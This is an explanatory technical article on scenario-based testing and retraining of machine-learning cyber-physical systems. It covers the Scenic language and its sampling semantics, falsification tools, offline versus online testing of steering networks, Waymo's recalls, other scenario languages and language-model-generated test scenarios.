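# Scenario-based testing and retraining of cyber-physical systems that use machine learning

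## What the testing and retraining loop is for

Scenario-based testing and retraining is a method for finding and repairing failures in cyber-physical systems that use machine learning. A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on the physical world, as in a car, an aircraft or a robot. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Engineers use a formal language to describe the situations the system will meet, and a program draws test cases from that description. The engineers then run the tests in a simulator and use the failures to improve the network.

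A neural network can steer a car by turning each picture from a camera behind the windscreen into a steering angle, which a controller then applies to the wheels. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) studied three public networks of this kind, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. The networks were trained on 33,808 frames of dashboard video, each paired with the angle at which a human driver held the wheel. Nobody wrote a rule for taking bends, so anything the networks can do on bends was learned from the video. The 5,614 test frames showed only sunny weather, so a good score on them is little evidence that a network can steer in rain.

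### Why recorded driving is not enough

The usual remedy for a weak network is more data. In *Scenic*, a paper on a language for describing scenarios, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out that real-world data is slow and expensive to gather because someone has to process and label it, and that some of the most important cases, such as car accidents, are rare or dangerous.

Large fleets face the same difficulty. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding two million a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Even so, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped buses. To recreate the situation, the district supplied a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought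 two cars (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Half a year later, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

A simulator removes the danger of physical testing and supplies correct labels automatically, but someone still has to choose what to simulate. Choosing scenes purely at random works poorly. Fremont and colleagues note that if a program places twelve cars uniformly at random, some will face sideways or backwards and others will overlap. A useful scene description has to rule out such arrangements while still allowing variety.

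### The basic terms

A scene is one arrangement of objects and conditions at a single moment. A scenario is a formal description of a class of situations, including how they unfold. In a probabilistic language such as Scenic, it is a distribution over scenes and behaviours. In road-vehicle standards, a scenario is instead a development through a sequence of scenes (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025, *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*).

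A configuration is one test case from a scenario, with a value set for every parameter. For the steering networks, Ul Haq and colleagues used 32 attributes of the road, vehicle, weather and surroundings, so each configuration was a list of 32 values. Rules excluded impossible or illegal combinations, such as a speed above 20 km/h on a steep curved road.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats an ODD as a space of scenarios, which engineers can describe in words or by parameters. A mismatch between the two descriptions is a major source of gaps in the requirements.

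In a closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what it senses next. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do, often written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or within a given time. In the steering example, the specification could require the car to always stay within a metre of the centre of its lane. Without a specification, there is no way to tell whether a run passed or failed, which is why the ISO definition of a test case, cited in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), includes pass/fail criteria as well as a scenario.

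### Four levels of description

Scenarios have to be described in words for people discussing hazards at the start of a project and in numbers for a simulator. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, therefore proposed three levels of description: functional, logical and concrete. A fourth level, abstract, sits between functional and logical. Menzel and colleagues thanked members of PEGASUS, a publicly funded German project on automated driving, for discussions. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, credit all four levels to PEGASUS, but Neurohr and colleagues date the first definition of the abstract level to 2021.

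Here is the situation that Menzel and colleagues used, at each level, with made-up numbers.

| Level | The same situation |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a two-lane motorway, a car follows a truck through a bend in the right-hand lane. |
| Abstract | The road is a curved two-lane motorway. At every moment, lane(car) = lane(truck) = right and position(truck) > position(car). |
| Logical | Lane width 3.5–3.8 m; curve radius 600–900 m; starting position of the car 0–50 m and of the truck 20–200 m; car speed 80–120 km/h; truck speed 60–90 km/h; the truck starts ahead of the car. |
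| Concrete | Lane width 3.6 m; curve radius 750 m; car at 10 m, truck at 70 m; car speed 100 km/h; truck speed 80 km/h. |

An abstract scenario states which relations must hold, and a solver then finds movements that satisfy them. A logical scenario lists every parameter that may vary. Neurohr and colleagues show that an abstract description can be far shorter, with a formula of fixed size representing a number of scenarios that doubles with every time step. However, abstract scenarios are harder to sample. Drawing thousands of cases from a logical scenario usually takes seconds, but for some logics no algorithm can always determine whether an abstract scenario has a solution.

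A concrete scenario that fixes only the starting conditions and the parameters is a configuration. The resulting run also depends on the car's software, so two steering networks can produce quite different drives from the same configuration.

### The steps of the loop

Engineers begin by describing the roads, vehicles, weather and behaviour that the tests should cover. They describe these rather than the pixels of the camera image because there are far too many possible images to search. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the number of possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels as 256^1,800,000, and nearly all of them are noise. A few dozen numbers are enough to describe a stretch of road with some traffic.

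A program then samples configurations, because even 32 attributes give far too many combinations to run them all. Ul Haq and colleagues put the number above 2^32, or about four billion. Their simulations of some 700 scenarios took around 350 hours, and at that pace one machine would need more than 200,000 years to run every combination. For their main comparison they ran 90 configurations, enough for every pair of attribute values to occur together at least once.

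The simulator runs each configuration. It renders the view from the camera, the network returns a steering angle, and the simulator moves the car by one time step. These steps repeat until the time is up. A wrong angle early in the run changes every view after it.

A monitor is a program that checks the record of the run against the specification. It can return pass or fail, or a robustness value, which measures by how much the run satisfied or violated the specification. If the car must stay within 1 m of the lane centre, a maximum deviation of 0.6 m gives a value of 0.4, and a maximum deviation of 1.5 m gives −0.5. A configuration that produces a violation is called a counterexample, and searching for counterexamples is called falsification.

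To understand why a system fails, engineers need to find what its counterexamples have in common. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that collects counterexamples in a table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature of the situation, and helps engineers look for features associated with failure. In the steering study, one such feature was the shape of the road, because Chauffeur was generally inaccurate on curves.

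If the cause of a failure lies in the training data, engineers generate new labelled images and retrain the network. Fremont and colleagues write a scenario for the underlying cause and draw new examples from it, because a network retrained with only the original counterexample added could memorise that one image.

After retraining, engineers test the system again because a repair can fail to fix the problem or break something else. The Waymo case shows why, although the company's fix was a software update that no public source describes as retraining. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the US road-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school-bus violations had occurred after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

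### Three uses

Some projects use only part of the loop. An engineer who wants to know how the system performs in rain can write a rain scenario, sample a test set from it, check the results and stop before retraining. An engineer with no particular condition in mind can describe the whole operational design domain (ODD) and search it for violations.

Training on rare events starts from a case already known to be hard, such as one car partly hiding another when a network has to detect both. Fremont and colleagues raised the share of these images in the training set without changing its size. The network then did better on these images and no worse on ordinary ones.

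To debug a single failure, an engineer writes it as a program, then holds some features fixed and varies others to find out which ones matter. *VERIFAI* describes a similar analysis of a March 2017 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where a driver turning left hit an autonomous car that was going straight. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden each car from the other. By varying the starting positions, the researchers could work out how early a warning from a "smart" intersection would have to arrive to prevent the crash.

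### When a component's error becomes the system's failure

Ul Haq and colleagues distinguish offline testing, which gives the steering network alone labelled images and measures the error in its steering angles, from online testing, which tests the whole car in a closed loop. They put the three networks through the same 90 scenarios both ways. A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car drifted less than about a metre. The two results differed in 41 scenarios for Autumn, 57 for Chauffeur and 54 for Komanda. In all but two of these 152 cases, the network passed offline and the car failed online. In one run, the error stayed below one degree in every frame, but the car ended more than 1.5 m from the lane centre because each error shifted it slightly and the shifts accumulated.

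The exact rates should not be applied to other systems. The cars drove poorly in the simulator, failing online in 72 to 76 of the 90 scenarios, and a better network would give different counts. But errors can accumulate with any network whose output moves the camera.

Many perception errors have no such effect. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) observe that a standard benchmark counts missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane the same as missing a car 10 m straight ahead. Using two large sets of recorded driving, they estimated how much braking, steering or lost speed each error would entail, and between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. Because the recordings include no control software reacting to the errors, Kaul and colleagues recommend the estimates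 for choosing cases to examine, not for certifying safety. The effect of an error also depends on where it happens and how fast the car is moving. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of perception failure did more harm to a fast car on the open road than at an intersection, and the reverse was true for a slow car.

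Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia based a search method on this difference. Their example was an automatic emergency braking system, in which a network classifies the camera image and a controller brakes for obstacles. They first simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. In conditions where the car stays safe with both, the classifier's mistakes are harmless. In conditions where it crashes even with the perfect classifier, another part of the system is at fault. They then search the remaining conditions, where the outcome depends on the classifier, for images that the real network gets wrong, and put each mistake back into the full simulation to see whether it leads to a collision.

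*VERIFAI* describes a test in which a neural network's mistake caused a simulated car to crash. The car had to steer around a disabled vehicle with traffic cones in front of it, and was meant to start changing lanes when the network estimated that the cones were less than 15 m away. When the disabled vehicle was orange, the network failed to detect the cones, so the car started changing lanes too late and crashed. The same mistake would probably have been harmless if the cones had been well away from the car's path.

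A system can also violate its specification when its perception works correctly. According to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the cars could yield to a school bus and then start moving again because the software had determined that they might be impeding the bus. Training on more pictures of school buses might not have fixed this, and testing the detector alone would have missed it.

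### Where the approach came from

The loop combines older techniques. Chip designers have long used constrained-random testing, in which engineers specify the legal inputs and a solver generates random inputs that comply. Software engineers contributed fuzz testing, which runs a program on many random or altered inputs to find failures. In control engineering, tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo searched simulated systems for violations of temporal-logic specifications. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia extended that search to closed-loop systems containing neural networks, to their knowledge for the first time. Retraining came from work on synthetic data. Before Scenic, a language for describing environments, other researchers had shown that networks trained only on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V could perform well on real photographs. In 2019, *VERIFAI* combined the search for failures,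 their analysis and the generation of new training data in one toolkit, using Scenic to describe the environment.

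## Describing operating situations in a formal language

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, in which a variable can hold a random draw as well as a fixed value. The first version (Fremont and colleagues, 2019) could describe only still scenes. The 2020 version added behaviour over time, and Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) extended the language to three dimensions in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*. The code below uses the version 3 syntax, in which `new` creates an object.

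### A scenario, line by line

Suppose an engineer wants to test how a car responds when it approaches a badly parked car that then pulls out. The program describing this situation begins by loading a model of the driving world.

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model
```

Scenic itself covers only geometry. A driving library adds lanes, kerbs, cars and pedestrians, and reads the road network from a standard map file. The library does not depend on a particular simulator, so Fremont and colleagues could run the same code in both CARLA and LGSVL.

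```
ego = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior()
```

The name `ego` marks the vehicle under test. The line gives no position, so Scenic uses the defaults for a `Car`, which place it at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. A ready-made lane-following behaviour drives the car in this example. In a real test, the software under test would replace it.

```
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
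badAngle = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
```

The first line picks a random point on the stretch of kerb visible from the test car and orients it along the road. The second draws an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to the left or right with equal probability. `Range` is a uniform distribution over an interval, and `Uniform` picks from a list with equal probability. Scenic also offers normal distributions and weighted lists, and an engineer can supply a distribution learned from data, such as the distances between cars in real traffic.

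```
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut()
```

The phrases beginning with `left of` and `facing` are specifiers, which set an object's position and heading. People describe positions in many ways ("3 m left of the taxi", "one lane left of the taxi", "10 m behind the taxi as seen from here"), and Scenic has specifiers for most of them. Specifiers can depend on each other. For example, the centre of a car whose side is half a metre from the kerb depends on the car's width, which depends on its model. Scenic works out the order in which to evaluate the specifiers and reports an error if the dependencies are circular. Without the words `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north.

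The behaviour `PullOut`, which has to stand above these lines in the file, controls the parked car over time.

```
behavior PullOut():
    trigger = Range(10, 20)
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(laneToFollow=ego.lane)
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < 5:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

The parked car waits until the test car comes within the trigger distance, which Scenic samples once, when the behaviour starts. The parked car then drives off in the test car's lane. At every time step, Scenic also checks the interrupt's condition, which is that the test car is less than 5 m away. If so, lane following pauses and the other car brakes fully for one step. Lane following resumes where it left off once the gap has opened again. Interrupts let an engineer add a complication to a ready-made behaviour without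 editing it. If there are several interrupts, later ones take precedence, so avoiding a collision can override overtaking a slow car.

Two requirements complete the program.

```
require (distance to parked) > 25
require[0.8] badAngle > 0
```

The first is a hard requirement, which every scene must meet. Without it, the parked car might start within its trigger distance and pull out at once. Some hard requirements are built in, such as the rule that objects must not overlap. Until version 3 of Scenic, every object also had to be visible from the test car by default. The release notes list the removal of this rule as a change that breaks older programs, so an old scenario may need an extra line to produce the same scenes.

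The second is a soft requirement, which must hold in at least 80 percent of scenes. Positive angles are anticlockwise, so where people drive on the right, this requirement turns the fronts of most parked cars towards the traffic.

An engineer can put all this in a named scenario, such as `ParkedCar`, and combine it with others. Scenarios can run at the same time or one after another, and an interrupt can switch between them. Scenic can also choose one at random, and the line `do choose {RedLightRunner: 2, Jaywalker: 1, ParkedCar: 1}` makes the red-light runner twice as likely as each of the others. If the road has no shoulder to park on, Scenic excludes `ParkedCar`, and the red-light runner's probability rises from one half to two thirds.

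### What a program means

A Scenic program defines a distribution, and each sample from it has two parts. One is an initial scene, which gives a value to every property of every object and to global settings such as the weather. The other is a policy, a function that takes the history of scenes so far and returns the agents' next actions. A sample contains no finished trajectories, because the simulator computes the physics and the parked car's path depends on what the test car does.

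To define the distribution, Fremont and colleagues imagine executing the program line by line and making a random choice wherever a distribution appears. Each possible execution then has a probability. Scenic discards every execution that breaks a requirement and rescales the rest so that their probabilities again add up to one:

P(execution, given the requirements) = P(execution) / P(all requirements hold)

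In a Scenic program with the single line `x = Range(0, 1)`, the chance that x lies between 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.1. Adding `require x > 0.5` rules out half of the executions, so Scenic divides the probability of the others by 0.5, and the chance of a value between 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. The result is a uniform distribution from 0.5 to 1. In practice, Scenic draws again until a scene meets the requirement, which is called rejection sampling.

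Discarding scenes has side effects. Requiring the parked car to be more than 25 m away also affects where the test car starts. If the test car begins near the end of its street, there may be no kerb more than 25 m ahead, and Scenic will then reject the scene whatever other values it draws. Starting points close to the next junction therefore become rarer.

A variable also keeps its value once drawn. After `x = Range(0, 1)`, the pair `(x, x)` always has two equal coordinates. To get two independent values, the scenario's writer has to use `resample(x)`. If two cars use the same random angle without resampling, they will be turned at the same angle in every test.

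For a soft requirement, written `require[p] B`, Scenic enforces the condition B with probability p and ignores it otherwise. If B holds with probability q when Scenic ignores the requirement, then it holds overall with probability p + (1 − p)q, which is at least p. In the parking example, p is 0.8 and q is about 0.5, so about 90 percent of the cars point towards the traffic.

This argument assumes that Scenic tosses once and keeps the result until it finds an acceptable scene. If it tossed again after every rejection, B could cause rejections only in the attempts that enforced it, so too many accepted scenes would come from attempts that ignored B. For a rare condition, with q = 0.1 and p = 0.8, B would then hold in 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 percent of scenes, compared with 82 percent with a single toss.

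Requirements can also apply over time. In the 2020 version, an author could require that something hold always or eventually. Version 3 accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "until". Vin and colleagues used this to generate training images in which a crossing car stays hidden until it is less than 75 m away. Their program also needed a correct visibility test. Earlier versions of the language ignored obstacles and would have labelled a car behind a building as visible, so users had to remove the wrong images by hand.

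A requirement determines which situations count as tests, while a specification determines whether the system passed. Writing "the cars never collide" as a requirement therefore discards every run that contains a crash. The mistake can also be less obvious. Under `require eventually ego in intersection`, Scenic discards any run in which the test car never reaches the junction, but a car that freezes 10 m short of it may be the kind of failure the engineer was looking for.

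### From one test case to a broad class

The same language can describe anything from a single test case to a very general scenario. Fremont and colleagues give four examples, from specific to general: a car at an exact position, a car near that position, a badly parked car, and any car on the road.

An engineer can start with a known failure and generalize it. One Scenic program reproduces a single scene from Grand Theft Auto V, at noon in bright sunshine, with the coordinates of both cars given to four decimal places. Adding the line `mutate` turns this scene into a scenario by making Scenic add normally distributed noise to the positions and headings. All the requirements still apply, so the noise cannot push one car into another. To vary a single feature, as in debugging, the engineer replaces its fixed value with a distribution.

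Conversely, an engineer can narrow a general scenario. Fremont and colleagues took a program for four cars facing roughly along the road and added two lines, setting the weather to rain and the time to midnight, to test poor driving conditions.

An engineer can also vary one feature in steps and leave the rest random. Vin and colleagues did this with a robot vacuum cleaner that had to clean at least a third of a furnished room within five minutes. They scattered 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 toys on the floor and ran 25 simulations for each number. Performance fell as the number of toys increased, and with 16 toys the robot failed in 44 percent of the runs. Earlier versions of Scenic could not describe this room because they treated objects as flat boxes viewed from above, so a robot under a table counted as colliding with it.

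### Other scenario languages

Scenic's main alternatives come from the car industry. ASAM, a standards body for automotive testing and simulation, publishes two languages called OpenSCENARIO. According to Bartocci and colleagues, the two languages have little in common apart from the name.

| Language | What the author writes | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic | Objects, distributions, requirements, and behaviours for the agents | Researchers, with industrial trials on a Boeing aircraft system and the Apollo driving software |
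| OpenSCENARIO XML | Triggers and manoeuvres, step by step | Engineers with well-defined cases to run in a simulator such as CARLA |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | Relations between vehicles that must hold at the start or end of each manoeuvre | Users of commercial tools such as Foretellix's Foretify, and recent research projects |
| M-SDL | Constraints and combinations of scenarios, with optional distributions | Its publisher is Foretellix, a maker of testing tools |
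| Paracosm | Programs in which objects react to each other, without distributions or declarative constraints | Academic researchers |

The descriptions of M-SDL and Paracosm come from Fremont and colleagues, who were comparing them with their own language, Scenic. They see Scenic's advantages as its concise descriptions of geometry, its central use of probability, and its applicability beyond driving.

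Bartocci and colleagues, by contrast, group Scenic with OpenSCENARIO XML as an "operational" language, in which the author has to spell out how a scenario unfolds. This description fits Scenic's treatment of movement better than its treatment of scene layout, where the author can state a condition and let the sampler find layouts that meet it. To describe an overtaking manoeuvre in the DSL, the author writes that one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, is later in the lane to the left, and finishes 5 to 10 m ahead in the same lane. A solver then has to find movements that satisfy this abstract scenario. In Scenic, the author would write a behaviour for the overtaking car and could then discard the runs in which it did not get past.

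The DSL standard does not include an official way to execute a scenario. RoadLogic (Bartocci et al., 2026) is an open-source system that executes scenarios written in a subset of the language. It first translates the scenario into a state machine whose transitions carry conditions, such as "the first car is now in the left lane". A logic solver then searches a coarse grid, with cells one metre long and one lane wide, for a collision-free plan that meets these conditions in order. The plan gives each car a series of waypoints, which a motion planner turns into trajectories that a real car could drive. A monitor checks the finished simulation against the original description. If the simulation does not match, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

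Bartocci and colleagues tested seven scenarios, including following, overtaking and avoiding an obstacle. They ran each scenario ten times, and all 70 simulations conformed to their descriptions. Most scenarios took minutes. But the runs were very similar, because the solver tends to change only the last step of the previous plan to make a new one. When the researchers sampled starting distances and other parameters first, the 50 runs of each scenario varied much more, but some did not conform to the description and others timed out. The tests involved only a few vehicles, and RoadLogic so far handles only highways.

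Even a correct script may not produce the intended encounter once the system under test starts to react. In the parking example, the other car never pulls out if the test car stops 30 m away. In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They divided each of six encounters, such as a cut-in and a left turn across traffic, into three stages. They tuned several methods of producing these encounters to one simulated driver, then tested them with a more assertive driver and a more cautious one. OSC2Runner, which executes DSL scripts in CARLA, completed all three stages with both drivers only for overtaking. The researchers' own system, which keeps adjusting the other cars' speeds, routes and roles, did so for all six encounters. Two simulated drivers are a small sample, but the experiment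 supports checking that the intended encounter took place before counting a run as a pass.

### Scenarios from text and crash reports

Writing scenarios by hand takes time and some knowledge of the formal language, so several groups have had language models write them. A generated program may not compile, may compile but not run, or may run but show the wrong situation.

In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) collected results from earlier work. In one study of 100 crash scenarios, 9 percent of programs compiled when the language model received only the task description, and 90 percent compiled with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. A small model trained for the task reached 99.9 percent, but only 58.7 percent of the programs that compiled produced a valid simulation. They also compared 13 models on 146 pairs of descriptions and Scenic programs, 30 of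 them reserved for testing. Eleven experts rated output from five of the models and ranked GPT-4o first. An open model small enough to run locally reached about 88 percent of GPT-4o's score.

Programs that compile but do not run often contain values that are acceptable individually but contradict one another. *Text2Scenario* (2025) reports such errors in a system that turns text into driving tests. With ChatGPT-4.0, 87.31 percent of the system's scenarios were executable, compared with 20.21 percent with ChatGPT-3.5. Human experts did clearly better, but they could run a script, see it fail and correct it as often as they liked, while the system could not check its work. These models are now old, and newer ones that can test their own code probably produce far fewer broken programs.

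Measuring whether a scenario shows the right situation is harder. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a language model converted short descriptions of collisions into Scenic. Most programs followed the syntax closely, and the remaining errors mainly involved complicated spatial relations and behaviours. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) compared a model's reading of 50 crash reports with versions written by hand. The model got the environment and the road network right every time. These are the easy parts because a report usually states the weather and the type of road, whereas the model has to infer the cars' movements from the narrative.

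In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) took the crash reports that US regulators collect on automated vehicles, sorted the crashes into 20 groups, and had GPT-5.2 write one scenario for each group. Seventeen scenarios matched their group in road type, how both vehicles moved, and whether there was a work zone. Of the other three, two had the second vehicle moving in the wrong direction and one wrongly included a work zone.

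A scenario that matches in this way may still differ from the real crash, because the model first rewrote each report to suit the simulator. In one group, the reports had no useful account of the incident, so the model invented a plausible one. Such scenarios are acceptable for finding new tests, but an engineer who wants to know whether a car would have avoided a particular accident needs to check the scenario against the original report.

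### What a description leaves out

Whoever writes a scenario chooses which features vary and how likely each value is, and the program draws cases only from within those choices. The parking scenario will never produce a car at 25 degrees to the kerb, a driver who pulls out when the test car is 40 m away, or a cyclist. Even a million successful runs would therefore provide no evidence of how the system handles these cases.

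The failure rate also depends on how probable the program makes each situation it includes. If a system fails only when the other car pulls out less than 12 m ahead, it will fail more often when the trigger distance ranges from 10 to 15 m than when it ranges from 10 to 20 m. Neither failure rate applies to real streets unless drivers there pull out at similar distances.

Default values also shape the data a scenario generates, although the person writing the scenario may never have looked at them. Fremont and colleagues trained a car detector on 4,000 images from general scenarios that left the weather at its default setting, which made rain less common than sunshine. On sunny middays, 85.7 percent of the cars the detector reported were really there, compared with 72.8 percent on rainy nights. The researchers suspected that the training set contained too few rainy nights.

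A description can also allow behavior that its author did not intend. RoadLogic found a run that met every condition of the overtaking scenario although no normal overtaking took place. The slower car in front had moved into the left lane, and the car behind ended up ahead of it there. Bartocci and colleagues noticed the problem by looking at the simulation, since the monitor checks only the written conditions and had accepted the run. They fixed the description by requiring the slower car to stay in its lane.

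Crash reports can point to situations that nobody thought of, but many are filtered out before simulation. Parashar and Fan began with 2,295 crashes and had 1,911 after removing reports with redacted accounts. They then kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because movements such as reversing were hard to reproduce. Only nine of these involved a work zone, the kind of place that led to one of Waymo's recalls. In the simulations, the test car often ran into the cones.

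## Drawing concrete test cases from a description

The parking scenario allows any trigger distance from 10 to 20 m, a range of bad angles and any stretch of kerb that the test car can see. A simulator needs a single value for each. The sampler, the program that picks these values, has to meet every requirement in the scenario without taking hours to do so.

### Rejection sampling

Scenic draws a value for every random quantity, checks the scene against the requirements, and starts again if the scene breaks any of them. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation* page, this produces exactly the distribution that the program defines. Moving an overlapping car aside instead might be quicker, but it would make some arrangements more common than they should be under that distribution.

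The cost depends on p, the chance that a draw is accepted. Let N be the expected number of tries. The sampler always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started, so

N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

Suppose an engineer requires the parked car to be near a junction, which is true of 10 percent of draws, and the weather to be foggy, which is true of 5 percent. If the two are independent, p is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and a valid scene takes 200 tries on average. About one scene in twenty takes more than 600. A third independent requirement that accepts 10 percent would raise the average to 2,000. With the first two requirements, the engineer can reduce the average from 200 tries to 10 by setting the weather to fog instead of drawing it at random and rejecting scenes without fog. The resulting scenes have the same distribution.

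If the requirements contradict each other, p = 0 and the sampler would run forever without Scenic's default limit on the number of tries.

Scenic can check a still scene quickly, but checking a requirement about how the scene unfolds takes far longer because Scenic has to run the simulation. The simulations in the steering study took about half an hour each. If only one run in ten met such a requirement, each usable test would take five hours on average.

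Three-dimensional scenes are harder to sample than two-dimensional ones. A condition that keeps half the range along each axis keeps a quarter of an area but only an eighth of a volume, and these fractions multiply with every object. *ProbRobScene* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) tested sampling on a scene containing a table with a robot arm at each side, two trays, a cube and a ceiling camera. Plain rejection sampling discarded an average of 213 scenes for each valid one. About half of the rejections came from objects in the wrong relative position, and most of the rest from collisions. Each check also takes longer in three dimensions, because Scenic 3 compares detailed shapes. Vin and colleagues report that quick tests for the simple cases make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

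### Pruning

Before the first draw, Scenic can also remove places that cannot be part of a valid scene, which reduces the number of tries. Fremont and colleagues describe four rules for this.

The containment rule applies when an object has a uniformly random position in a region R and must fit inside a region C. Scenic shrinks C by the object's minimum radius, which is the shortest distance from its centre to its edge, and draws positions only from the part of R inside the shrunken region. For a car 2 m wide and 4.5 m long, the minimum radius is 1 m. On a road 8 m wide, the rule removes a 1 m strip along each side and leaves the middle 6 m. A car centred in either strip would extend past the edge of the road whichever way it faced, so the rule discards no valid scenes. It still allows some invalid ones, because a car facing across the road needs 2.25 m on each side of its centre. The ordinary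 check still has to catch those scenes.

The orientation rule applies when a scenario limits both the distance and the angle between two cars, as in "an oncoming car within 30 m". Scenic divides the roads into polygons, each with a single direction of traffic. For each polygon P, it finds the polygons whose direction would satisfy the angle condition, expands them by the maximum distance, and keeps only the part of P that the expanded polygons overlap. Suppose a one-way street 200 m long turns into a two-way road at its far end, and no other road is near. Scenic keeps only the last 30 m of the street for the first car, because the oncoming car must be in the opposite lane of the two-way road and at most 30 m away. If each car may deviate from the road's direction by 5 degrees, Scenic loosens the angle condition by 10 degrees.

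Some arrangements are too wide for some roads. If the second car must be at least 7 m to the side of the first and at most 20 m away, a road 5 m wide cannot hold both, so the cars must be on different roads. The size rule therefore keeps only the parts of a narrow road that lie within 20 m of another road. If a narrow road is 200 m long and is close to other roads only at its ends, the rule keeps 20 m at each end, or 40 m in total.

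The reachability rule uses time limits to rule out starting points. If a car must enter a junction within 10 seconds and cannot exceed 15 m/s, it has to start within 150 m of the junction, so Scenic can discard every point further away. If the car must also stay on the road, Scenic can measure the distance along the road, which rules out more points if the road winds.

Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds, per scene, and that pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more. They chose the scenarios themselves, and most had only a handful of cars. A crowded scene with many requirements could take far longer. The Scenic version 3 documentation lists only the containment and orientation pruning rules as currently applied, so an engineer whose scenario depends on the other two may have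 to narrow the starting region by hand.

### No branching on random values

Outside behaviours, a Scenic program cannot contain an `if` or a loop that depends on a random value. For example, it cannot draw a number from one to four and then create that many cars. Fremont and colleagues wrote a separate scenario for each number of cars when they trained their car detector.

Because a Scenic program cannot branch on random values, every execution creates the same objects, linked by the same formulas. Scenic can therefore work out before sampling which region a car's position comes from, how narrow the car can be and how far it can be from its neighbour. The pruning rules depend on these facts. If such branches were allowed, a program with ten yes-or-no branches could have 1,024 versions to analyse.

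The restriction is often easy to work around. According to the Scenic tutorial, a program can still filter a list and pick a random item from what is left, such as a random two-lane road. Behaviours may branch freely because their effects depend on the simulator's physics, which Scenic does not model and so could not analyse in advance.

### Constructing valid cases directly

A sampler can avoid most rejections by using the shape of the valid region. Innes and Ramamoorthy describe each region as an intersection of half-spaces, meaning the points on the permitted side of a set of flat boundaries. "On the floor", "in front of the table" and "inside this box" combine into one list of boundaries. To draw a point, their program starts somewhere inside the region, follows a line through that point in a random direction, finds where the line meets the boundaries, and jumps to a random point between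 them. After enough jumps, every point in the region is equally likely. In 100 scenes of the robot table, the program rejected no samples. But the method needs convex regions, and the space left between other objects is usually not convex, so in general the program still has to reject samples in which objects collide.

RoadLogic, the system that executes declarative road scenarios, also uses a constraint solver for the movements. Bartocci and colleagues write the problem as an answer set program, a list of facts and logical rules for which a solver finds consistent solutions. At each time step, every car takes exactly one action, which sets its change of speed and whether it moves over one lane. Other rules forbid collisions and lane changes in consecutive steps. The solver first looks for a short plan, then adds one step at a time until the plan meets all the conditions in order.

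Drawing plans at random would work badly because few of them would amount to an overtaking manoeuvre. If each of two cars had nine possible actions per step, there would be about 10^19 plans of ten steps. A solver can rule out whole groups of plans at once, but it returns the first suitable plan it finds, regardless of its probability. This is why RoadLogic's runs were so alike until the researchers sampled the starting parameters. Even then, the solver often timed out on the hardest scenario, overtaking a car that has to keep its lane. If the solver times out more often at some starting distances, those distances will be under-represented in the finished tests.

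### Spreading tests over the space

Independent random draws tend to clump. Ten draws of a trigger distance between 10 and 20 m leave an average of 3.5 of the ten one-metre intervals untested (10 × 0.9^10). However, independent draws make it straightforward to estimate the failure rate under the scenario's distribution.

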